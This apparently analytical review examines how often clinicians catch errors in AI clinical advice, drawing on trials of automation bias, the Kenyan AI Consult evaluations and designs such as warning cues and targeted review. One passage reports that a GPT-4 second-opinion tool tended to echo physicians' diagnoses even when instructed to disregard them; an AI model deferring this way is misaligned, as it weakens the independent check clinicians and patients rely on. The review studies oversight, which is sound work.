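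The gain becomes a loss when R is more than 1.8 times W (0.643 ÷ 0.354 = 1.8). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses the same fraction to measure how well people use advice, and calls it the appropriate reliance ratio.

In the experiment, R was 48 and W was 171, a ratio of 0.28, so CORA was far from doing net harm. In Amoei and colleagues' invented audit of 1,000 cases, R was 60 and W was 80. At the experiment's rates, advice would correct about 51 wrong decisions and make about 21 right ones wrong.

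The ratio of R to W depends on how good the clinicians and the AI each are. If their errors are independent, h is the share of cases clinicians get right alone, and a is the share the AI gets right, then:

R ÷ W = [h ÷ (1 − h)] × [(1 − a) ÷ a]

Setting this equal to 1.8 shows how accurate clinicians would have to be, working alone, before the advice made them worse.

| AI accuracy | Clinician accuracy at which advice starts to do net harm |
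|---|---|
| 75% | 84% |
| 87.5% (CORA in this experiment) | 93% |
| 95% | 97% |

A tool could therefore make a general practitioner better at handling skin conditions but a specialist slightly worse at handling routine ones. The specialist might also be better at resisting wrong advice, which would raise the limit.

The break-even ratio of 1.8 is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 spoiled answers. The confidence interval for RSR alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 3.0 for the ratio. When physicians thought a citation supported the advice, the ratio was only 1.2, because they followed right and wrong advice at almost the same rate.

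The calculation also gives every answer equal weight. If changing a right decision to a wrong one did twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good, the limit would fall to 0.9. That could be true of a tool that usually corrects minor omissions but occasionally leads a doctor to leave an infection untreated.

Average accuracy can hide these trade-offs. If the physicians had copied every answer from CORA, they would have scored 87.5%, better than the 82.6% they achieved by using their own judgement. But they would also have spoiled all 48 of their right answers where CORA was wrong, instead of 17. A manager who looked only at the averages would miss this and might conclude that physicians should defer to CORA more. Taking the advice only when it was right would have given 94.0%.

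Low RAIR can keep clinicians from benefiting from an accurate model. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone.

### How far the results apply

**Experience.** In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still failed to resist them more than half the time. Experts did better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called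 63% unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot rule out a modest effect on experts. A hospital that tests a tool only with senior staff may learn little about how junior doctors will perform with it.

**Training.** Qazi and colleagues showed that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect of flawed advice. Their trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced that effect. As Sánchez points out, the same errors might have done more damage to physicians without the course. The other trial in Pakistan doesn't settle this either, since all of its participants were trained too. It showed that trained physicians gained from an LLM's advice, but this is little evidence of how well they rejected its mistakes.

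**Planted error rates.** The advice was wrong in 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts, 30% of the mammograms in the main test and half the cases in Qazi and colleagues' flawed group. Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones would require far more participants. A hospital should not approve a tool that is wrong so often, so clinicians will usually see errors less frequently in practice.

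If errors were rarer than in the experiment, automation complacency might push the catch rate below one in three. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts in their experiment may have made the physicians less vigilant. But clinicians in practice can also question the patient or call a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone.

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often drafts contain errors and how often physicians catch them. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and physicians catch a third of those, about 13 of the 20 serious errors in 1,000 drafts will reach patients. That is far fewer than the experiment's error rate would produce. But a physician would review about 150 drafts for each serious error she caught, so she would get little practice at catching them and little visible reward for reading closely.

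**Older models and artificial errors.** The AI in the mammogram experiment was simulated, and Jabbour and colleagues ran their survey in 2022 and early 2023. Qazi and colleagues used the older GPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warning cues, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but its researchers also inserted errors into three of six cases, so the newer model did not make those errors more realistic.

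Better models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer for clinicians to catch. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5 instead, it answered 93.0% of their multiple-choice test questions correctly. The test included only questions for which the search had found enough material, so CORA would probably do worse on unfiltered questions from a clinic.

Clinicians will not necessarily catch a larger share of errors when AI makes fewer of them. A stronger model may stop making the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that come with a plausible argument and a relevant source. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were worst at resisting mistakes of that kind.

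## Whether clinicians catch AI errors in live care

Researchers don't plant errors in live care, so they have to find the AI's mistakes before they can count how many clinicians caught. In two studies of the same tool in Kenya, clinicians rejected about 40% of the advice that reviewers considered harmful or unsafe. That figure is uncertain, partly because patients' records don't reliably show what clinicians noticed.

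### Why catch rates are hard to measure

The right answer is often unknown. Suppose an AI recommends antibiotics for a child with a fever and a cough, the clinician prescribes them and the child gets better. The child might have recovered without them, so the outcome does not show whether the advice was wrong. Reviewers can judge the advice from the notes, but they may disagree with each other, and they never examined the child.

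A doctor can catch an AI error without leaving any record of it. If she reads a bad suggestion and dismisses it, her note looks the same as if she had never read the suggestion. A doctor who ignores the tool completely will therefore appear to catch every harmful suggestion to change her plan.

The final record can also differ from what happened. A clinician may copy into the note the AI's advice to refer a patient to hospital, but the patient may decide not to go. The clinician may also give the right dose but leave the AI's wrong dose in the note.

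When an AI drafts text, the hospital can compare the draft with the final version. Guo and colleagues report that studies of drafted replies to patients often measure message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. But *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected details such as drug doses and also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. Counting changes does not separate the corrections from the reformatting.

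Clinicians asked to report AI errors can report only the ones they notice. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They produced 7,545 notes in two months and rated 356 of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of the rated notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If the physicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the true rate would be about 11%.

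Omissions are probably the most undercounted errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record* that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognising what is missing.

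### Harmful advice from AI Consult

The most detailed count comes from Penda Health's clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. They randomly sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for its fullest feedback. Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's original notes, the AI's advice and the final record for 1,469 visits.

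The physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). They classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final record. They did not act on the other 48, which gives a catch rate of 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). If partly adopted advice counted as caught, the rate would be 78%. The fairer figure depends on what the clinician left out, because someone who skips an unnecessary test but prescribes the wrong drug has not caught the error that matters. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients harmed by these recommendations.

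AI Consult also helped clinicians correct their own mistakes. In 118 visits, its advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. The paper's abstract describes the risk as fully removed in all 118, but the results section reports full removal in 67 and partial removal in 51. Subtracting the 67 harmful recommendations from these 118 visits isn't enough to calculate a net benefit, because the dangers may not have been equally serious.

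In another 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Helpful advice therefore reduced the risk in about a quarter of cases (118 of 480), while 58% of harmful recommendations appeared in the record. Agweyu and colleagues calculate 22% for the helpful advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

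That conclusion may be too strong, because when the researchers audited the major safety concerns, most turned out to be omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" such advice by keeping to her plan, but she has to change the plan to benefit from a correction. The 67 cases probably include many of these shared errors, so they overstate how many mistakes the AI introduced. The shared errors are still failures of oversight, and physicians also missed errors of this kind in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

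The ratings are uncertain. Most records had only one physician reviewer, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. Reviewers also had to infer from the notes whether the AI had prompted a change, since a clinician might already have planned it but not yet written it down. Two of the four physicians who set the reference answers for training the reviewers worked for Penda.

### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

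The evaluation had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better or worse with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues tested this in their later trial, published in June 2026. The trial used the second version of AI Consult, which runs automatically. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

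The odds of treatment failure were slightly higher with AI before adjustment (odds ratio 1.08) but lower with AI after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77). These odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not.

The result probably reversed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics and clinical officers. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with AI and 585 without. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

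| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 24 of 800 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic that sees sicker patients. The trial's statistical model adjusts for this by accounting for the clinic and the clinical officer.

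Neither result shows an effect. The raw difference is 0.15 percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

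The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest change. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on such outcomes. The researchers call the tool safe because they found no serious event that it caused, but they acknowledge the trial could have missed rare harms.

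The tool did improve what clinicians wrote. Experts were more likely to judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinical officers had used the tool. This fits the earlier results of Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*.

Treatment failure is also a poor measure of the catch rate. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so an AI error that the clinician misses may never affect the outcome. If the tool prevents some failures and causes others, the two effects can cancel out. Sebin and Karaman Sebin use the two Kenyan studies to argue for measuring the AI's errors, clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes separately.

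### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

To examine clinicians' responses, a panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 AI outputs from the trial with red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. According to Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram, the panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
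|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs, a catch rate of 40%. This is close to the 42% in the earlier evaluation, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (27% to 56%) because there were so few unsafe outputs. Of the 11 outputs in the panel's worst category, clinicians rejected six, partly followed two and fully followed three.

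They rejected only 22% of the safe advice, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. But they fully followed 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the safe advice.

The panel also judged whether each decision to follow or reject the advice was justified, and concluded that 716 of the 1,000 (71.6%) were not. In most of these 716 decisions, clinicians failed to use good advice rather than accepting bad advice.

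| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed | 180 | 15 |
| Partly followed | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 284 | 716 |

The diagram does not show how many of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following unsafe advice, but the number is at most 25 (3%), because clinicians fully or partly followed only 25 unsafe outputs.

The panel considered 214 outright rejections of the AI's advice unjustified. Of all the rejected outputs, 26 were neutral or unsafe, so at least 188 of the 214 were rejections of safe advice. By the same reasoning, clinicians followed safe advice only in part without justification at least 446 times. Together, these account for at least 634 (89%) of the 716.

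A clinician who ignores good AI advice usually leaves the patient no worse off than without the AI, while one who follows bad advice may cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. Some of the "unjustified" decisions may also have had good reasons that were not recorded, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

The review covered only red alerts, where the tool had already flagged a problem in the notes, so it cannot show how often the tool gave a dangerous plan a green tick or how often clinicians noticed the danger anyway.

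### Errors left in hospital summaries

Checking a summary of a hospital stay is a different task because the errors are scattered through a long text. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested this task at NYU Langone Health in New York, using real records from 100 past admissions. The test was a timed rehearsal for a pilot, not live care.

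Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) each had ten minutes to read a patient's chart and three minutes to improve a summary. For each admission, they edited both the AI's draft and the summary written by the patient's own clinicians, without being told which was which. Eight attending physicians then read the charts and compared the edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 ratings.

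The attendings looked for confabulations, meaning false or invented statements.

| Which edited summary had fewer confabulations? | Ratings |
|---|---|
| The one clinicians had first written | 52 (26.0%) |
| The one the AI had drafted | 19 (9.5%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |

In 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured the clinicians' version, the attending thought it only slightly better. Many of the AI's faults were awkward wording or events in the wrong order. But these faults remained after a resident had checked the draft, and the residents had changed less of the AI's text (31.5%) than of the clinicians' (44.8%). A hospital would therefore have been wrong to treat light editing as a sign of accuracy.

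In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them, so the study cannot give a catch rate or show that this effect caused the remaining errors. The AI drafts may have had more errors to begin with.

The researchers acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have left more errors in place than a doctor would leave in practice. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not read a whole chart at once and had to work from summaries of summaries. This often put events in the wrong order, and newer models do not need the workaround. Attendings did, however, rate the AI versions as more complete.

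A smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, did check what happened to a known error. Researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one confabulation, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the item missing from the AI draft in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that many of the omissions were minor.

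### Higher catch rates in imaging and dictation

Clinicians can catch far more errors when they can see the evidence. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI tools that look for bleeding in the skull on CT scans with radiologists who could see the AI's results.

| | AI alone | Radiologists with AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |

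The study does not report a catch rate, but these totals give a minimum. The radiologists rejected at least 289 of the AI's 293 false alarms, or 99%, even if all four of their own false alarms came from the AI. By the same reasoning, they found at least 33 of the 45 bleeds the AI missed, or 73%.

Radiologists read the whole scan themselves, so they can check the AI's false alarms against the image and find bleeds the AI did not mark. The AI tools raised a false alarm on about one in eight scans without a bleed, which gave radiologists plenty of practice in rejecting them. The comparison included no radiologists working without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI caused any of the radiologists' 12 misses.

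Catch rates can vary even within imaging. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The researchers included more cancers than a screening service normally sees, which may have made readers more reluctant to dismiss a suspicious mark.

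Dictated notes also seem easier to check than summaries. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, but an LLM can put the wrong date or diagnosis into a sentence that reads well.

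## Designing case review that catches more errors

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) argues that review by clinicians cannot be relied on to keep patients safe from AI errors. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

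Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinicians already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention. Clinicians often cannot see how the AI reached its output, but they still have to judge whether that output suits the patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the same people to treat patients and reliably correct complex software, and they object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who consider this kind of oversight mostly symbolic, made a similar case in June, according to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a post on a health information forum.

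One reply is that review fails when a hospital adds it to a clinician's job without changing anything else. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that involving a clinician is not enough. They want hospitals to give reviewers knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

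Trials so far only partly support the idea that better design helps clinicians catch more errors. Warning cues look promising, reminders to think harder have mostly failed, and the remedy that would save the most time is untested. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible standards for success: the clinician and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone.

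### Warning cues

A nudge changes what clinicians see without limiting what they can do. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of flawed diagnoses in Pakistan, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

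According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating sets the colour of the light.

| Light | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85% and the three models gave ratings of 90%, 80% and 70%, the average of 80% would turn the light red.

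Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, physicians given flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those given sound advice, so the cues may recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different physicians and models.

The score measures overall diagnostic reasoning in both cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it is not the share of errors caught. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain in the three flawed cases was about 15 points.

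The trial also can't show which cue helped. Clinicians' expectations may matter, since in 10 of 11 studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, their existing attitude to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice. But an accuracy figure can reassure people too much. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that an AI was 96% accurate, and suspect that this kept them trusting it after it began to fail.

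The coloured light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so other LLMs had a good chance of spotting them. In practice, the models that rate a recommendation may make the same mistake as the tool that produced it, especially as one of the three, GPT-5.1, is also the model behind ChatGPT-5.1. A green light on a wrong answer could make the error harder to catch. The light needs three extra model calls per recommendation but takes little of the clinician's time, so a hospital could easily test it on errors its own tool has made.

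### Who judges first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may fix on it and stop looking for alternatives. Asking her to answer first should prevent this, but her answer may influence an LLM that reads it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting AI before answering with consulting it afterward. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise those answers.

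| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders met the lower of Schlicker and colleagues' standards but not the higher one. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, although physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These results provide little evidence about catching errors, because the AI was usually right and a physician who copied it would have done well.

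After the trial, Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI sometimes followed the physician even when the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. Because it listed five diagnoses, it could repeat the physician's three and still add others, but an AI that tends to agree is a weaker check. AI Consult also reads what the clinician has written before it comments, which may be one reason it endorsed some wrong plans in Kenya.

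A hospital can avoid this by sending the model the chart without the clinician's answer and revealing the model's answer only after she has recorded hers. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge a case before the model does or in parallel with it. Neither group in Everett and colleagues' trial worked this way.

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice may also abandon a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

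In the last ten recordings, all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a participant's score was also the share of AI errors they caught. It averaged 52% among those who answered before seeing the advice and 65% among those who saw the advice first. Guessing would give 50%. The answers that the first group gave before seeing the advice had not become significantly less accurate, so these participants were giving up correct answers. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing the AI's decline before the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The decline was unusually steep, and the researchers had mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten recordings, so the result may not apply to subtler faults.

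Some tools make suggestions while the clinician is still talking to the patient, which leaves the clinician little chance to form an independent view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one such tool with 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it.

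When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. The 38.8% is a useful baseline because doctors would have made those mistakes anyway. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the tool. One of the researchers is affiliated with its manufacturer.

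Asking clinicians to answer first also takes more time. Cases in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 688 seconds when clinicians answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

### Explanations and options

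An explanation can help a clinician check an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as citations did in the dermatology experiment. Heatmaps barely reduced the harm from Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites research with 731 participants across five studies, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This may explain why some explanations help more than others. A link to a dated kidney result could make an answer that easy to check, but a heatmap still leaves the clinician to interpret the whole X-ray.

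Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last column of the table gives a range where the rate depended on whether the explanation was also wrong.

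| Form of advice | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

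In the last column, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Part of the gain came from the AI being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The benefit remained after adjusting for this, but it was not statistically significant in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

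The radiologists did worst when the AI gave a list of five diagnoses. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon, yet the radiologists usually accepted the AI's first choice when it was wrong. But the AI erred on different cases in each format, so differences between those cases may explain some of the gap.

Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis. At 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about half a minute to read. For a hospital with 500 outputs, that adds up to more than four hours of clinicians' time a day.

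Giving clinicians several options did not help in sepsis care either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients in up to six complex cases. The AI had done better than the original doctors across 6,928 past patients, but its advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The table shows how often physicians chose an optimal one.

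| Advice | Physicians' choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation. They did significantly better than with options to avoid, but not significantly better than with no advice. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Several physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, while some who saw several options found them confusing.

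A single recommendation still had some influence on physicians, who chose the exact treatment it named in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without AI. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. A hospital that counted only acceptances and rejections would miss the adjusted plans, which accounted for much of the benefit.

### Forced reflection

Teaching clinicians to question their first impression long predates LLMs. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested such teaching on 191 senior medical students in Canada. Most took a 90-minute seminar on two common errors: stopping after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a familiar diagnosis over a rarer one that fits better.

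The students took a test more than three weeks later. In cases with two diagnoses, 52% of those with the training looked for a second one, compared with 48% of those without it. In cases where the familiar answer was wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the trial could have missed a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. It also involved no AI, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI output.

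An on-screen checklist made no meaningful difference to how many cases doctors and medical students solved, although a prompt at the moment of decision might be expected to work better than a seminar weeks earlier. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomly assigned participants to solve ten cases with or without the checklist. The checklist contained questions about how sure they were, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Those with the checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases, and those without it solved 3.1.

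Only 76 of 300 participants gave usable answers, so the trial might have missed a modest benefit. O'Sullivan and Schofield also suspect that some people clicked through the checklist without thinking. In separate interviews, doctors said the checklist improved their thinking, so a hospital that relied on a staff survey would have judged it a success. The checklist group took about 11 seconds longer per case. That difference could be due to chance, but at 500 outputs a day it would add about an hour and a half of work.

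Requiring people to reflect on AI advice has had mixed results. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, but only 39.7% when they had to complete a reflection step. *AI Watchdog*, however, reports that three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI advice when 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the methods that reduced overreliance most to be frustrating or cumbersome. Busy clinicians may look for ways around such methods.

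A narrower question might be more useful than a general instruction to reflect. For example, a doctor could have to enter the date of the kidney result before accepting a lower antibiotic dose. She would then have to look at the result, which is where the error would be. None of these trials tested such a question.

### Checking fewer outputs properly

Toro-Tobon and colleagues' point about time is hard to address by changing the screen. Amoei and colleagues propose reducing the number of outputs that need a careful check. Their triggers for review include an unsupported citation or agreement with an unsafe assumption in the model's output, different answers when the model runs twice on the same input, and a rare, atypical or very urgent condition in the patient.

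In this example, where all figures are invented, an LLM produces 500 outputs a day and 5% of them are wrong. A check in which a clinician opens the chart takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. A 24-second skim catches 30%. The triggers flag a fifth of the outputs, and these contain 70% of the errors.

| Review | Staff time per day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real check of all 500 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 20 | 5 |
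| Skim of all 500 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Real check of the flagged 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 14 | 11 |

Carefully checking every output catches the most errors, but it would take two clinicians more than eight hours each. If the hospital can spare only 3 hours 20 minutes, carefully checking just the flagged outputs catches nearly twice as many errors as skimming every output. Skimming would do better only if it caught more than 56% of errors (70% × 80%).

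Of the 11 errors that targeted review misses, the reviewer looks at 3.5 but fails to notice them, and the other 7.5 are among the 400 outputs that nobody checks. If users still skim those outputs, they will catch about two more errors, but it will take another 2 hours 40 minutes.

An 80% catch rate may also be optimistic, since clinicians in Kenya rejected only about 40% of harmful advice. At 40%, a real check of all 500 outputs would catch 10 errors, and a check of the 100 flagged outputs would catch 7. Reviewers may stay more alert when checking only the flagged outputs, though, because 17.5% of those are wrong, compared with 5% overall.

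The kinds of errors the triggers miss matter as much as the number they find. Software can detect an unsupported citation fairly easily, but a reply that ignores a patient's black stools contains nothing suspicious, so the hospital needs triggers based on the patient's message as well as the AI's draft. It should also check a random sample of unflagged outputs. Checking 20 a day would take 40 minutes, and over 30 days the sample would include about 11 errors, enough for a rough estimate of what the triggers miss.

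Amoei and colleagues have not tested targeted review against checking every output, and they suggest that comparison as the next study.

### A second clinician for disagreements

When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician. In the thyroid example, a colleague would examine the scan without knowing which opinion came from the AI. If the colleague also saw a harmless cyst, the endocrinologist would not have to justify skipping the biopsy on her own judgement alone.

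At the error rates in their invented audit, 500 cases would include 40 in which only the clinician is wrong, 30 in which only the model is wrong and 7.5 in which both are wrong. If the clinician and the model disagree only when one of them is right, the second clinician would review 70 cases, which would take nearly six hours at five minutes each.

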